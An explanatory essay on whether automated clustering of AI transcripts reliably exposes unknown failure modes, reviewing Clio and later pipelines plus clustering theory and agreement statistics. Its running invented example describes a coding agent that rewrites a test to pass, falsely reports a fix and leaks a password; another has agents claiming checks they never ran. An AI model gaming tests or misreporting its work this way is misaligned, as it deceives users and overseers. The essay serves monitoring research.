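# How far automated clustering of AI transcripts can be trusted to reveal unknown failures

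## How a pipeline turns transcripts into named clusters

Automated clustering of AI transcripts sorts large collections of model conversations and agent runs into groups that nobody defined beforehand. A transcript is the full record of one conversation or run, including the messages, the tool calls and any reasoning the model wrote out. Software groups similar transcripts together, and a language model names each group. AI companies use the method to learn what people do with their products and to look for failure modes, which are recurring ways a model's behaviour departs from what its developers or users wanted.

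Clustering is appealing because benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) "can only test for issues we think to look for", as *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) puts it. No team could read every transcript, since users send AI assistants millions of messages a day and a single agent run may hold hundreds of steps. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 252,557 sessions from two deployed agent systems in six weeks and judged them too expensive to read in full, even with a language model. Its system instead searches for behaviour that a developer has already described, using lightweight programs to scan for signs of it and a small model to check the hits. To build the catalogue of known problems, the team still had to set aside 20,000 sessions and have a model note whatever looked wrong in them.

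Clustering is meant to supply such descriptions from the data. Statisticians have argued for decades about how far to trust the groups a clustering algorithm returns, and social scientists have had much the same argument about how they sort interviews and field notes. Both arguments depend on the details of the procedure.

### Clio, step by step

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published Clio in December 2024, and many later systems followed its design. Clio is a pipeline, an automated sequence of steps that turns sampled transcripts into named clusters. An invented example helps show what the pipeline keeps and what it discards.

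Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a failing test in a billing program. At step 17 of a 64-step run, the agent prints a settings file containing the database password into its log. It then tries three repairs, which all fail. At step 41 it rewrites the test to expect the wrong date that the program produces. The test passes, and at step 64 the agent reports the bug as fixed.

Clio starts by drawing a random sample of conversations, sometimes after filtering them. Before the 2024 US elections, for example, a small model answered yes or no to whether each conversation had to do with politics or voting, and Clio kept only the conversations marked yes. Clio either gives every conversation the same chance of being picked, or draws individual model outputs and keeps the latest one drawn from each conversation, along with everything before it. The second method picks long conversations more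 often, because they contain more outputs, and it can also cut them short. If the latest output drawn from the billing run came from step 30, the pipeline would receive a record that stops eleven steps before the agent touched the test.

Next, Clio reduces each transcript to facets, which are single aspects such as its language, length or topic. A simple program can count the turns, but a language model has to identify the topic by answering a question about the conversation. One standard question is "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?", and the instructions limit the answer to two sentences without proper nouns or personal details. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs roughly $49, including $45 for this step, which they assume shrinks a conversation of 1,000 tokens (word fragments) to a summary of 100.

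No later automated step goes back to the transcript, so most of the information loss happens when the transcript is summarized. Some of the loss is simple error. In one published example, a user wanted a caption for a clip on why small businesses should use video marketing, and the summary changed this to digital marketing. The choice of question matters more. For the billing run, the standard question would produce something like "The user asked for help repairing a failing test", which is accurate but doesn't help an analyst find failures, because it describes the user's request and not the agent's conduct. If the analyst asked what the agent did wrong, the answer might be, "The agent changed a test's expected value so that it would pass, and reported the bug as fixed." This is much more useful, but it leaves out the password, because a two-sentence answer tends to have room for only one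 mistake.

An embedding model then turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that act as coordinates, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Clio's embeddings have 768 numbers each. The position reflects the whole summary, including its subject matter. A sentence about an agent that falsified a test may well land beside one about an agent that corrected a faulty test, since the two share most of their words. No later step can repair this. *RAILS* (2026), a paper on sorting customer-support tickets, lists the problem as a structural limit of every system that embeds first and clusters afterwards, because errors in the embedding carry through to all later stages.

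The clustering algorithm, k-means, then puts each summary into exactly one of k groups. If the billing run's summary goes into cluster 212, it belongs only to that cluster, no matter how close it was to cluster 213.

To name a cluster, Claude receives 50 summaries drawn at random from it and, for contrast, the 50 summaries outside the cluster that are nearest its centre. Claude then writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words. Suppose cluster 212 holds 400 runs in which the agent edited a test, and that the agent had good reason to do so in 300 of them and was tampering in the other 100. About a dozen of the 50 sampled summaries would describe tampering. "Edit test files to resolve failing checks" would be a fair name for all 400 runs, but it would not show that 100 of them involved tampering.

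Thousands of clusters are too many to read, so Clio organises them into a tree. It embeds the clusters' names and descriptions, groups them into neighbourhoods of about 40, and has Claude propose broader categories for each neighbourhood. Claude then merges duplicate categories, places every cluster under the one that fits best, and renames each category to match the clusters placed in it. The analyst decides roughly how many categories the top level should have. The target for each level in between is the size of the level below multiplied by a constant ratio, (top ÷ base)^(1/(L − 1)) for L levels. With 1,000 base clusters, 10 top categories and three levels, the ratio is the square root of 1/100, or one tenth, so the target for the middle level is 100 categories.

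Cluster names quickly lose detail at higher levels of the hierarchy. Tamkin and colleagues give an example from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. A question about graphics-card load while training a language model and a question about the metaphysics of everyday concepts both fall under the top-level heading "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". The billing run would be grouped under editing tests, then debugging, then software development, and nothing in that last label suggests a failure.

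People choose the sample and the question, then have no further role until the clusters are ready to view. In ordinary use, Clio deletes clusters with too few accounts or conversations, uses a model to remove any description that reveals private information, and shows analysts the rest as a map or a tree. Safety runs skip both privacy protections, and a few authorised employees can open the conversations in a cluster if its title worries them. Anthropic's plain-language account, *Clio* (2024), gives "incite hateful behavior" as an example of such a title, but a title like "Edit test files to resolve failing checks" would not raise concern.

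### Who decides how many clusters there are

In k-means, the analyst must choose the number of clusters, k. The algorithm starts with k provisional centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. This procedure is meant to minimise the sum of the squared distances ‖x − μ‖² between each point x and the centre μ of its cluster.

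Seven points on a line, at 1, 2, 3, 10, 11, 12 and 30, illustrate the consequences. Most people would see two groups of three and a stray. With k = 3, the best solution matches this, with the stray as its own cluster, and the sum is 4. With k = 2, the best solution leaves 30 by itself and groups the other six together, for a sum of 125.5. Splitting the points between 3 and 10, as most people would, gives 274.75. With k = 7, the sum drops to zero because every point is its own centre. The lowest achievable sum never rises as k grows, so the sum alone cannot be used to determine which k is right.

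Anthropic's staff adjust k, the number of clusters, to the size of the dataset. They keep the values secret because someone running a network of fake accounts could use them to work out how much traffic they could send without it forming its own cluster. Tamkin and colleagues use k-means because they found that it works well for marking out neighbourhoods in what they take to be a continuous spread of conversation types.

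McInnes and Healy (2017), in *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering*, would call k-means a partitioning method, and they complain that practitioners often confuse partitioning with clustering. Partitioning assigns every point to a group, while clustering, in their stricter sense, looks for subsets that naturally belong together and may leave points out. For exploratory work, they want an algorithm that gives some sign when the data contain no clusters. K-means gives no such sign and will divide even a featureless cloud of points into k groups.

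The alternative is HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions. For each point, it measures the core distance, which is the radius needed to include a set number of neighbours. It then treats the distance between two points as the largest of their actual distance and their two core distances, which moves isolated points further from all the others. Next, the algorithm links all points that lie within some threshold of each other, gradually tightens the threshold, and records how the groups break up. If a fragment smaller than the minimum cluster size breaks off, the algorithm drops its points from the group. If a group breaks into two or more fragments that are all large enough, the algorithm counts a true split. Finally, it keeps the groups that last over the widest range of densities.

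With a minimum cluster size of three, the point at 30 drops out of the seven early, and the other six split into two groups of three once the threshold falls below 7. Both groups stay intact over a wide range of lower thresholds, so HDBSCAN returns them as two clusters and leaves the point at 30 unassigned.

The analyst didn't specify how many clusters to find, but did choose the minimum cluster size. With a minimum of four, neither trio could have formed a cluster. The analyst now has to decide how small a group may be instead of how many groups there are. That is easier to decide sensibly, but it can determine whether a rare failure shows up at all.

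### Clustering single steps, and clustering errors

Two systems from 2026 change the input to the clustering algorithm. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) clusters the individual steps of agent runs instead of whole runs, and embeds the text of each step directly, without summarising it first. This avoids a language model call for every transcript. In the simplest version, k-means groups the steps, and a language model labels each cluster from a few steps near its centre, without access to the other labels.

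A slower version uses a coding agent, which treats every clustering as a proposal. The agent reads steps from the middle of a cluster and from its edge, where mixing is easier to see. It splits mixed clusters, merges near-duplicates, and names clusters only after their membership has settled. Dar also lets clusters use different rules for admitting steps. A step can go to the nearest centre, to the first cluster whose text pattern it matches, or to the cluster whose written definition it fits best. To match steps to definitions, a decision model picks from fixed options that include "None of these". Dar still labels this method experimental. Steps from new runs go into the existing tree by the same rules, and the tree does not change until someone publishes a new version.

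The clustering method changes what the groups are about. Dar took 87,140 steps from four agents that were judging a code scanner's warnings, and built two trees from them. One used text patterns and grouped the steps by what the agent was doing, such as tracing data or recovering from an error. The other used k-means below its first level and grouped the same steps by what the code was about, such as SQL queries, redirects or container settings.

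In the billing example, Taxi would do better than Clio on the password because it embeds step 17 separately. It would do worse on the deception because editing a test and announcing success are 23 steps apart, and only the connection between them makes them a failure.

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the mixing of a question's subject with the model's mistake. The system generates questions with known answers, tests a model on them, and collects the ones it gets wrong. Embeddings of the questions alone would group these failures by topic, so a second model first describes each error by comparing the tested model's answer with the correct one. The system embeds each question together with its error description and clusters the results with HDBSCAN. To name a cluster, it gives a language model a few failures from the centre and several from the edge. It pairs each failure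 from the edge with the most similar question that the tested model got right, to show where the failure ends and keep the name from being too broad.

Because HDBSCAN is strict, it left between 31.7% and 50.5% of cases in no cluster across the five tested models for which Huang and colleagues report the figure. *OmicsBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on bioinformatics research, uses much the same method on failed attempts. People edited every name and definition by hand and sorted the failure modes into five families.

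Both systems cluster only what an earlier check has marked as a failure. That is reasonable for bioinformatics answers or quiz questions, which can be compared with a right answer. If the check for the billing run were whether the tests pass, the run would count as a success, and no pipeline of this kind would receive it.

### The same work done by hand

Social scientists have long sorted text into categories they devise themselves. They label passages of text by category, which they call coding. The best-known tradition for finding new categories is grounded theory, which Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss set out in 1967. Its researchers develop categories from the material instead of testing a hypothesis they already had.

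*Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu et al., 2026) automates grounded theory for agent transcripts and describes three layers of coding. In open coding, the researcher tags whatever seems meaningful in each document. Axial coding links these tags across documents, for instance as causes, conditions or consequences, and groups them into categories. Theoretical coding connects the categories into an account of what is going on. The named categories and their definitions form a codebook, which the researcher keeps revising against new material, a practice called constant comparison. Every category stays linked to the passages it came from, so readers can check it.

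An open coder would probably put at least four tags on the billing run, for printing a password, repeating repairs without a new diagnosis, rewriting the test, and reporting a false success. Each step of Clio has a rough counterpart in this kind of work.

| Pipeline step | Counterpart by hand | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Choosing what to read | Clio draws once, at random; in grounded theory the categories found so far guide the next choice |
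| Facet summary | Open coding | One answer to a preset question, instead of many tags with quotations |
| Embedding and clustering | Axial coding | Resemblance forms the groups, not cause or consequence |
| Naming | Writing a codebook definition | The name comes after membership and does not decide it |
| Hierarchy | Theoretical coding | A tree files categories under broader ones but explains nothing |
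| Human review | Constant comparison | Reviewers mostly inspect finished clusters; a coder goes on changing the categories |

The mismatch over axial coding is probably the most harmful one for research on failures. Lu and colleagues criticise an earlier system, LOGOS, for replacing axial coding and the stage after it with semantic clustering. In the billing run, for example, the three failed repairs plausibly led to the tampering. A human coder would record that link, which is useful to a developer because it suggests where to intervene. Embeddings don't represent it. A sentence about repeated repairs isn't much like one about a rewritten test, so the two tend to go to different clusters and the link is lost.

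A codebook definition is a rule that two people can apply separately to the same transcript, so someone can measure how often they disagree. The name and description of a k-means cluster look like a codebook entry, but the rule for membership is distance to a centre, and the name is a guess, made afterwards, at what the members have in common. *RAILS* describes the practical result for support tickets, where engineers have to reverse-engineer several components of the system to explain why a ticket landed in a given topic. The definition-based clusters in Taxi avoid this problem because the description itself determines which transcripts belong.

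### Proposing, assigning and counting

A named cluster with a percentage beside it combines three steps that human coders can keep separate. Proposing a category means suggesting, for example, that agents sometimes rewrite tests to get a pass. Assigning means deciding whether the category applies to each transcript. Counting means claiming how common the behaviour is in the traffic the sample came from. Tamkin and colleagues' finding that web and mobile application development made up over 10% of a million Claude conversations depends on all three steps.

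Each can be wrong even when the others are right. Suppose the 400 runs in cluster 212 came from a sample of 100,000. An analyst opens a few, finds the tampering, and renames the cluster "Rewrites tests to get a pass". The name is an excellent proposal, because the behaviour is real and nobody had thought to look for it. But the assignment is poor. Only 100 of the 400 members fit the name, a precision (share of flagged items that are correct) of 25%. If another 150 cases of tampering sit in other clusters because their summaries were mostly about billing or dates, the cluster has caught 100 of 250, a recall (share of true items found) of 40%. The cluster's size implies a rate of 0.4%, while the true rate in the sample is 0.25%. The estimate is not wildly off, but only because the 150 missed cases partly offset the 300 runs that don't belong.

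*The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of language models that must combine what each of them knows, used clustering to find kinds of failure but not to count them. Its researchers had a model describe what went wrong in 700 failed conversations, with a prompt that named no candidate failures. They clustered the descriptions into sixteen themes, then used their own judgment to group the themes into four stages of dialogue at which things break down. They wrote a separate prompt for each stage, and an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether a text meets a stated description, applied all four to every conversation without seeing the cluster labels. They then checked the judge against three experts who worked blind. Because the counts came from the judge, bad clustering could have made the study miss a category, but it could not have inflated a count by putting the wrong conversations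 together.

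## Whether clusters correspond to real kinds of behaviour

A developer who calls a cluster valid could mean any of four things. The weakest claim is that the embeddings of its transcripts lie close together. The second is that the transcripts share a property that someone can describe. The third is that this property is something the model does rather than something the user asked for. The strongest is that the transcripts have a common cause, so that one change to the model or its instructions would affect them all.

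The first three claims are true of cluster 212, the 400 test edits that included 100 cases of tampering. Its summaries lie fairly close together, they share a property, and editing a test is something the agent did. But the shared behaviour is usually harmless, and even the 100 cases of tampering may not have a common cause. Some agents may have tampered because the user insisted on a passing test, and others because their training had rewarded passing tests. A developer would have to fix these two problems differently.

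Distances between embeddings show only how close transcripts are in the embedding space. Someone has to read the transcripts in a cluster to find out whether they share a property and whether that property belongs to the model. Establishing what causes the property requires an experiment.

### Clusters in data without groups

K-means can produce groups that look convincing from data that has none. For example, the whole numbers from 1 to 12 are evenly spaced along a line, but with k = 3 the best solution splits them into 1–4, 5–8 and 9–12. This reduces the sum of squared distances from 143 for a single cluster to 15, a drop of about 90%. It also puts 4 and 5 in different clusters, although they are as close as any other neighbours. With k = 4, the algorithm returns four equally neat groups of three.

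Real transcripts may well resemble this line, since Tamkin and colleagues describe Clio's data as a continuum "rather than discrete, well-separated clusters". They also warn that several of Clio's clusters may describe the same behaviour. Clusters can still help people find transcripts, as postal districts help people find addresses, but counting them is not a reliable way to learn how many kinds of behaviour there are.

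Most people want neighbouring items to share a cluster, and they also want all the members of a cluster to be alike. These wishes conflict when items are spread continuously. *Clustering* (2018) illustrates this with points scattered next to each other along a long line. Keeping all neighbours together puts the whole line in one cluster, including the two ends, which are nothing alike.

The same thing could happen with transcripts. Suppose that one agent corrects a wrong date in a test, another loosens the test to accept either date, a third removes the date check, and a fourth deletes the test. Each summary is close to the one before, but the first describes routine maintenance and the last describes destroying evidence of a bug. An analyst who wants a category for tampering has to decide where along this chain it begins, because the distances between the summaries don't show where.

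### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no clustering method can have three properties that each look reasonable. A method, for this purpose, takes the distances between items and returns a partition, which puts every item in exactly one group. The properties are:

- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same positive number leaves the clusters unchanged, just as switching from miles to kilometres should.
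- Richness: for every possible partition of the items, there is some set of distances for which the method returns it.
- Consistency: if items in the same cluster move closer together or stay put, and items in different clusters move apart or stay put, the clusters do not change.

Richness implies that the method puts all the items in one cluster for some set of distances, P, and puts each item in its own cluster for another set, Q. If we multiply every distance in P by a number large enough that each one exceeds its counterpart in Q, scale invariance requires the method to still return a single cluster. But we could also get these enlarged distances by starting with Q and moving the items apart. Since the items in Q were all in different clusters, consistency requires the method to keep each one in its own cluster, which contradicts the single cluster required by scale invariance.

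Each method in use lacks at least one of the three properties. K-means lacks richness, because with k set to 1,000 it cannot return 40 clusters, even if there are 40 kinds of behaviour. A rule that joins any two items closer than some fixed distance lacks scale invariance. *A Uniqueness Theorem for Clustering* (2012) replaces richness with a weaker version that covers only partitions into a fixed number of groups. It then adds a fourth property and shows that only single linkage, which repeatedly merges the two groups whose closest members are nearest to each other, satisfies all four. Single linkage is a poor choice for the chain of test edits, because it readily links items through their neighbours and so tends to put maintenance and sabotage in the same cluster.

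Consistency is the property most open to objection. Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* that moving a cluster's members closer together can create new groups inside it. Suppose the 300 honest edits in cluster 212 moved much closer together, and so did the 100 cases of tampering, while the distance between the two groups stayed the same. No two members of the cluster have moved apart, so a consistent method must keep all 400 in one cluster, even though they now form two distinct groups.

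A hierarchy avoids this choice because it can contain the large cluster and both of its parts. Kuroda and colleagues prove that hierarchical versions of the three properties are compatible with each other, and with a fourth requirement that the result must not depend on how the items are labelled. Infinitely many methods satisfy all four, and their results differ a great deal, but the methods in any finite collection all find the clusters that are far enough from everything else. This is reassuring if the failures form such isolated groups, but it doesn't help much if the data are a continuum, as Tamkin and colleagues believe theirs to be.

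It also doesn't extend to every method that builds a tree. Several popular ones, including complete, average and Ward linkage, fail the conditions. Any method that always splits groups in two also breaks the rule about labels. If three items are equally far apart, a two-way tree has to pair two of them first, and the distances don't determine which two.

### Good for what?

Some statisticians reply that the search for a single correct clustering is misguided. Von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon argue in *Clustering* that researchers should always study clustering in the context of its use. They would rather have a classification of clustering problems, with ways to evaluate each type, than another attempt at an algorithm that is best for everything.

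Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, distinguishes a constructive aim, which is to divide the data for a practical reason whether or not the groups differ in any deep way, from a realist aim, which is to discover a distinction that exists outside the analysis. A team that splits 100,000 transcripts among ten reviewers has a constructive aim, and k-means would serve it well. If the same team then reports that its model tends to tamper with tests, it is making a realist claim, and clusters that were good enough for dividing up the reading may not support it.

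Realist aims are harder because a real category need not form a cluster. Hennig gives the example of an attitude survey, where men and women are a meaningful division of the respondents but their answers may not form separate groups. He also argues that k-means is unsuited to finding biological species, because they can vary widely in size and geographical range and k-means heavily penalises large distances within a cluster. *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015) adds that such methods do not take into account whether gaps separate the clusters. Like a species, deception probably varies too widely to form a compact cluster, because an agent can mislead people about almost anything, in almost any words.

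Researchers who want to find real kinds of behaviour therefore have to say how the distinction they care about would show up in the data, and choose a method that suits it. *Onset of a conceptual outline map* (2023) argues that even then the clusters are not guaranteed to correspond to meaningful categories, because the calculation constructs a classification whatever the researcher hoped to find.

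Hennig denies that this makes every cluster good. He borrows from the philosopher Hasok Chang the idea that reality is whatever is not subject to one's will. Researchers can draw a category wherever they like, but they can't decide whether other people will be able to apply it or whether acting on it will work. Hennig's argument matters more for failure research than Kleinberg's theorem, because the gap between real categories and data clusters affects every algorithm, while the theorem covers only partitions and depends on a disputed condition.

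One of Clio's successes fits this view. It produced a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were engaged in coordinated abuse, and removed them. The cluster helped staff choose which accounts to investigate, but the evidence of coordination came from the accounts.

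### PARLEY's balanced tree

*PARLEY* (Hernandez and Wilson, 2026) gives a clear example of a taxonomy whose shape the analysts chose. Pairs of agents running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, solved four kinds of puzzle. Each agent lacked some information or tool that its partner had, so the two had to talk. GPT-4o then listed the mistakes in all 400 conversations, including the successful ones, and produced 1,621 descriptions.

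The researchers embedded these descriptions and grouped them by Ward linkage, which starts with each item in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the sum of squared distances, the same quantity that k-means is designed to minimise. They cut the tree into three branches, then split each in two, to get what they call a "balanced taxonomy". GPT-4o proposed names for the groups, and the researchers revised them to match concepts from cognitive science.

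| Branch | Share of mistakes | Its two parts |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 11.6% | Visual interpretation (5.6%), spatial reasoning (6.0%) |
| Adaptation | 36.3% | Progress tracking (15.1%), feedback integration (21.2%) |
| Coordination | 52.1% | Verification (34.7%), grounding, meaning clear communication (17.4%) |

The taxonomy's balance comes from the procedure that produced it. Verification alone holds about three times as many mistakes as the whole Perception branch, but it is left undivided while Perception is split into two subcategories. Cutting the tree at four branches, or splitting each branch in three, would have given an equally tidy result, so the taxonomy can't be evidence that agents fail at collaboration in six ways.

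The taxonomy may still be useful. Hernandez and Wilson wrote six instructions based on it, and average success rose from 60.5% to 70.5% in 200 new conversations. This doesn't confirm the six categories, because the agents received all the instructions at once. The instructions also contain nothing specific about reading images or planning routes, which are the two Perception failures. The route-finding puzzle still improved the most, by 13 percentage points, but that ranking could be chance with only 50 new conversations per puzzle. General advice to heed feedback and stop repeating failed attempts might have worked just as well without any taxonomy.

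### What a silhouette score measures

Analysts often support a clustering with a silhouette score, which compares how close each point is to its own cluster with how close it is to the nearest other one. Let a be the point's average distance to the other members of its cluster, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The point's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), and the dataset's score is the average over all points. Scores run from −1 to 1. In the usual reading, given in HTW Dresden's *Quality Measures for Clustering*, a high score means the point sits in a well-separated cluster, a score near 0 means clusters overlap, and a score near −1 means the point is closer to another cluster than to its own.

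The twelve evenly spaced points contain no groups, yet they can still get a respectable silhouette score. With three clusters, the point at 2 has an average distance of 1.33 to the rest of its cluster and 4.5 to the next one, so it scores 0.70. The points on the boundaries between clusters score only 0.20, and the average over all twelve is 0.50. With two clusters the average is 0.57, so an analyst who picked k by silhouette score would choose two clusters over three and might report that the data fall into two types. For comparison, the earlier seven points (1, 2, 3, 10, 11, 12 and 30), split into two trios and one outlying point, score 0.73. A silhouette score is informative only when compared with the score the same procedure would give on structureless data of similar size and spread.

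Even a score far above that baseline would support only the weakest of the four claims, because the formula uses only distances. If the embedding places transcripts by subject, a high score shows that the subjects are well separated.

### Islands on a flat map

Many pipelines also display their results as dots on a two-dimensional map, where clumps of dots look like natural groups. In the 768 dimensions of Clio's embeddings, up to 769 points can all be the same distance from one another. On a flat page, at most three can, so a map of four or more such points has to misstate some distances. For example, drawing four equally distant clusters at the corners of a square makes the diagonals 41% longer than the sides, so some pairs of clusters look less related than others when they aren't.

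UMAP, a widely used program for drawing these maps, links each point to a chosen number of its nearest neighbours, then arranges the points on the plane by pulling linked points together and pushing others apart. Many neighbours stay neighbours, but the size of a group of points and the width of the gap beside it don't reliably show the original distances. The pushing can also create gaps where the original data had none.

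Biologists, who use UMAP to sort cells by gene activity, disagree about how much its distortions matter. Critics think they are bad enough that the maps should not guide analysis. Defenders answer that a map can suggest a hypothesis if it keeps neighbourhoods roughly intact, provided that someone then tests the hypothesis on the full data. That condition seems right for transcripts too. The transcripts in an odd-looking cluster are worth reading, but the cluster's shape on the map is no reason to believe they show a new failure mode.

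The order of clustering and mapping also matters. Hernandez and Wilson clustered the full embeddings, with 3,072 numbers each, and used UMAP only to draw the result, so the map could not have created their clusters. It also could not independently confirm them, because the map and the clusters came from the same embeddings. A pipeline that flattens the embeddings before clustering builds the map's distortions into the clusters.

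### Subject or conduct

The biggest obstacle to reading clusters as kinds of behaviour is that embeddings often group texts by topic. Suppose a sample contains ten agent runs on invoices, ten on travel bookings and ten on laboratory results, and in two runs from each set the agent claims to have checked figures in a file it never opened. Grouping the runs by topic would split the six false claims across three clusters.

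In a simplified example, each summary's embedding consists of two numbers. The first represents the subject, with invoices at 0, travel at 10 and laboratory results at 20. The second represents conduct, with 0 for an honest run and 2 for a false claim. The subject has the wider range because most of the words in a typical summary are about it.

With k = 3, k-means returns one cluster per subject, and the sum of squared distances is 19.2. A language model might call the clusters "Reconcile invoices", "Arrange travel bookings" and "Summarise laboratory results", and all three names would be accurate. A fifth of the runs in each cluster contain the same deception, but no cluster is about it.

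Changing k doesn't solve the problem. With k = 2, the algorithm merges two neighbouring subjects and leaves the third alone, for a sum of 519.2, whereas dividing the runs into honest and dishonest would give 2,000. With k = 6, the false claims separate from the honest runs, but into three clusters of two, one for each subject. Their names would probably mention invoices, bookings and laboratory results, so they could easily end up far apart in a tree like Clio's, and somebody would have to notice that all three show the same habit.

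Grouping the runs by subject gives a silhouette score of 0.93, while grouping them by honesty gives 0.02. An analyst who relied on the score would therefore reject the only grouping that reveals the deception.

Using the summary step to ask about the agent's conduct can reduce the problem. Hernandez and Wilson also told GPT-4o to describe each mistake without mentioning anything specific to the puzzle, so that the puzzles' vocabulary would not determine the clusters. Even so, 96.7% of the visual-interpretation failures came from a grid-filling puzzle, 81.6% of the spatial-reasoning failures from a route-finding puzzle, and 63.7% of the feedback failures from a puzzle about describing abstract shapes. Only the verification failures were spread across all four puzzles, with no more than 33.4% from any one.

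The general descriptions may have kept traces of the puzzles. The puzzles may also have provoked different mistakes, since an agent can misread a grid only in a puzzle that has one. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because each puzzle was designed to test a different skill. Hernandez and Wilson fitted a statistical model that allowed for differences in success rates between puzzles, and found that five of the six patterns were still associated with failure. They conclude that the patterns generalise across tasks. This is hard to accept for visual interpretation, because nearly all its cases come from one puzzle and it was the one pattern without a significant link to failure. A fairer test would use several puzzles that require the same skill in different settings.

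### Subtracting the task and the software

In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried more systematically to remove the effect of the setting. They collected 345,667 agent runs from 21 benchmarks and analysed a sample of 27,803, covering 80 models, 12 types of task and 50 harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). To find out whether models have stable traits, they used factor analysis instead of clustering. Factor analysis looks for measurements that rise and fall together. It can also confuse the model with its setting, since a model that appears mostly in coding benchmarks could seem to have traits that really come from the coding tasks.

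They computed 318 features for each run. Of these, 211 describe the sequence of actions, such as how often planning follows evaluation, and rely on labels that a language model assigned to each step from a fixed list. The other 107 are measures of word use. For each feature, the researchers then fitted the equation

y = μ + α(task) + β(harness) + γ(model) + e

where y is the feature's value in one run, μ is a baseline, the next three terms are the contributions of the task, the harness and the model, and e is whatever remains. They subtracted the estimated task and harness contributions and kept the rest. The model term has to be in the equation even though they don't subtract it. Without it, a harness used mainly by one model would absorb that model's habits, and the subtraction would delete them.

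A simple version of this would work for the example of the false claims. Subtracting each subject's average puts every run at 0 for subject, with honest runs at −0.4 for conduct and dishonest ones at 1.6. K-means with k = 2 would then separate them perfectly. But suppose the agent had made false claims in all ten laboratory runs and in no others. Subtracting the averages would make the laboratory runs identical to the honest ones and remove the failure from the data. The method of Zhao and colleagues preserves differences between models on the same task, but it would still remove a failure that all the models shared on one task.

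After the subtraction, the researchers applied three filters. A feature had to give similar averages when they split a model's runs on a task into random halves, and 179 of the 318 passed. It also had to rank models in a similar order on different tasks, which left 118. At least a tenth of its remaining variation also had to be between models rather than between runs of the same model, which left 79. Even for the most distinctive feature, the use of "we", slightly more than half of the variation was between runs of the same model.

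Factor analysis reduced the 79 features to six traits, which the researchers named planful, deliberate, talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist. Some of the names go beyond what the features measure. For example, a model scores high on "responsible" if it often writes words such as "we", "you", "please" and "thanks", which shows that it is polite but not that it can be trusted with a database.

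The researchers repeated the analysis twelve times, removing one type of task each time. The two traits based on actions returned almost unchanged in all twelve trials. The language traits were less stable, and the analysis found four of them in only six trials. "Absolutist", which measures words like "never" and "always", became almost unrecognisable when software engineering was left out.

Two details suggest caution about the other results. A person labelled 56 steps to check the language model's labels, and Cohen's kappa between the two sets was only 0.30. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. For the label "evaluate", kappa was −0.16, slightly worse than chance. Since one language model labelled every step, some of the stability of the action traits could reflect consistent biases in its labelling. The published scores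 also list Claude Opus 4.5 twice, under a dated and an undated name, with "absolutist" scores of −0.66 and 2.38. If these are the same model, as the names suggest, the gap of three standard deviations must come from something the adjustment failed to remove or from which runs were listed under each name.

Broad differences between models remained after the adjustment, most convincingly in how much they plan and analyse. But the cross-task filter would be a mistake for someone looking for failures, because it discards behaviour that distinguishes models only on certain kinds of work. Test tampering, for example, can occur only in tasks that have tests. A developer would do better to subtract the task and harness effects, keep the features that vary by task, and read the transcripts to find out which of those features reflect the model.

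## Whether the same transcripts give the same clusters twice

Reliability is the degree to which a repeated analysis gives the same result. For example, a reliable pipeline that reports test tampering would report it again if rerun on the same transcripts. Developers have to check reliability separately for assigning transcripts to existing categories and for producing the categories.

High agreement on how to assign transcripts to categories is little evidence that a second analysis would produce the same categories. Suppose two teams read the same 1,000 agent runs. One team writes a codebook based on what the agent did wrong, with categories such as falsifying a test or exposing a password. The other bases its codebook on when the run went wrong, with categories for planning, editing and the final report. Members of each team might agree with each other on every transcript, so both teams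 could report perfect agreement even though their codebooks have no categories in common.

### Agreement beyond chance

The usual measure of agreement between two coders is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of transcripts on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each flagged transcripts at random at their usual rate.

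Suppose two coders each flag 10 of 1,000 transcripts for tampering, with 5 in common. They agree on these 5 and on the 985 that neither flagged, so raw agreement is 99%, nearly all of it from unflagged transcripts. Chance alone would produce agreement of 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9802, so kappa is 0.0098 / 0.0198, or about 0.49. If the coders had flagged no transcripts in common, they would still have agreed on 98%, but kappa would have been slightly below zero.

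Kappa is also sensitive to small changes when a failure is rare. If the two coders had both flagged 6 of the same transcripts instead of 5, kappa would have risen from 0.49 to 0.60. If they had each flagged 500 transcripts, the same 99% raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.98.

Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement instead. It is defined as α = 1 − D_o / D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the amount expected by chance. For two coders giving yes-or-no answers it is almost the same as kappa, and both come to 0.495 in this example. Alpha is more flexible, because it can be calculated for any number of coders, even when some of them skipped transcripts. It can also count small disagreements as less serious than large ones, for instance when coders rate severity from 1 to 5. This makes it suitable for a team of ten reviewers who read only partly overlapping sets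 of transcripts.

The choice of measure can matter a lot. Halpin's *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding* compares kappa and alpha with several alternatives, including Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. For the two coders above, AC1 is 0.99, even though each coder missed half of what the other flagged. Kappa is therefore the better guide for someone looking for rare failures.

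### How well people agree about agents' failures

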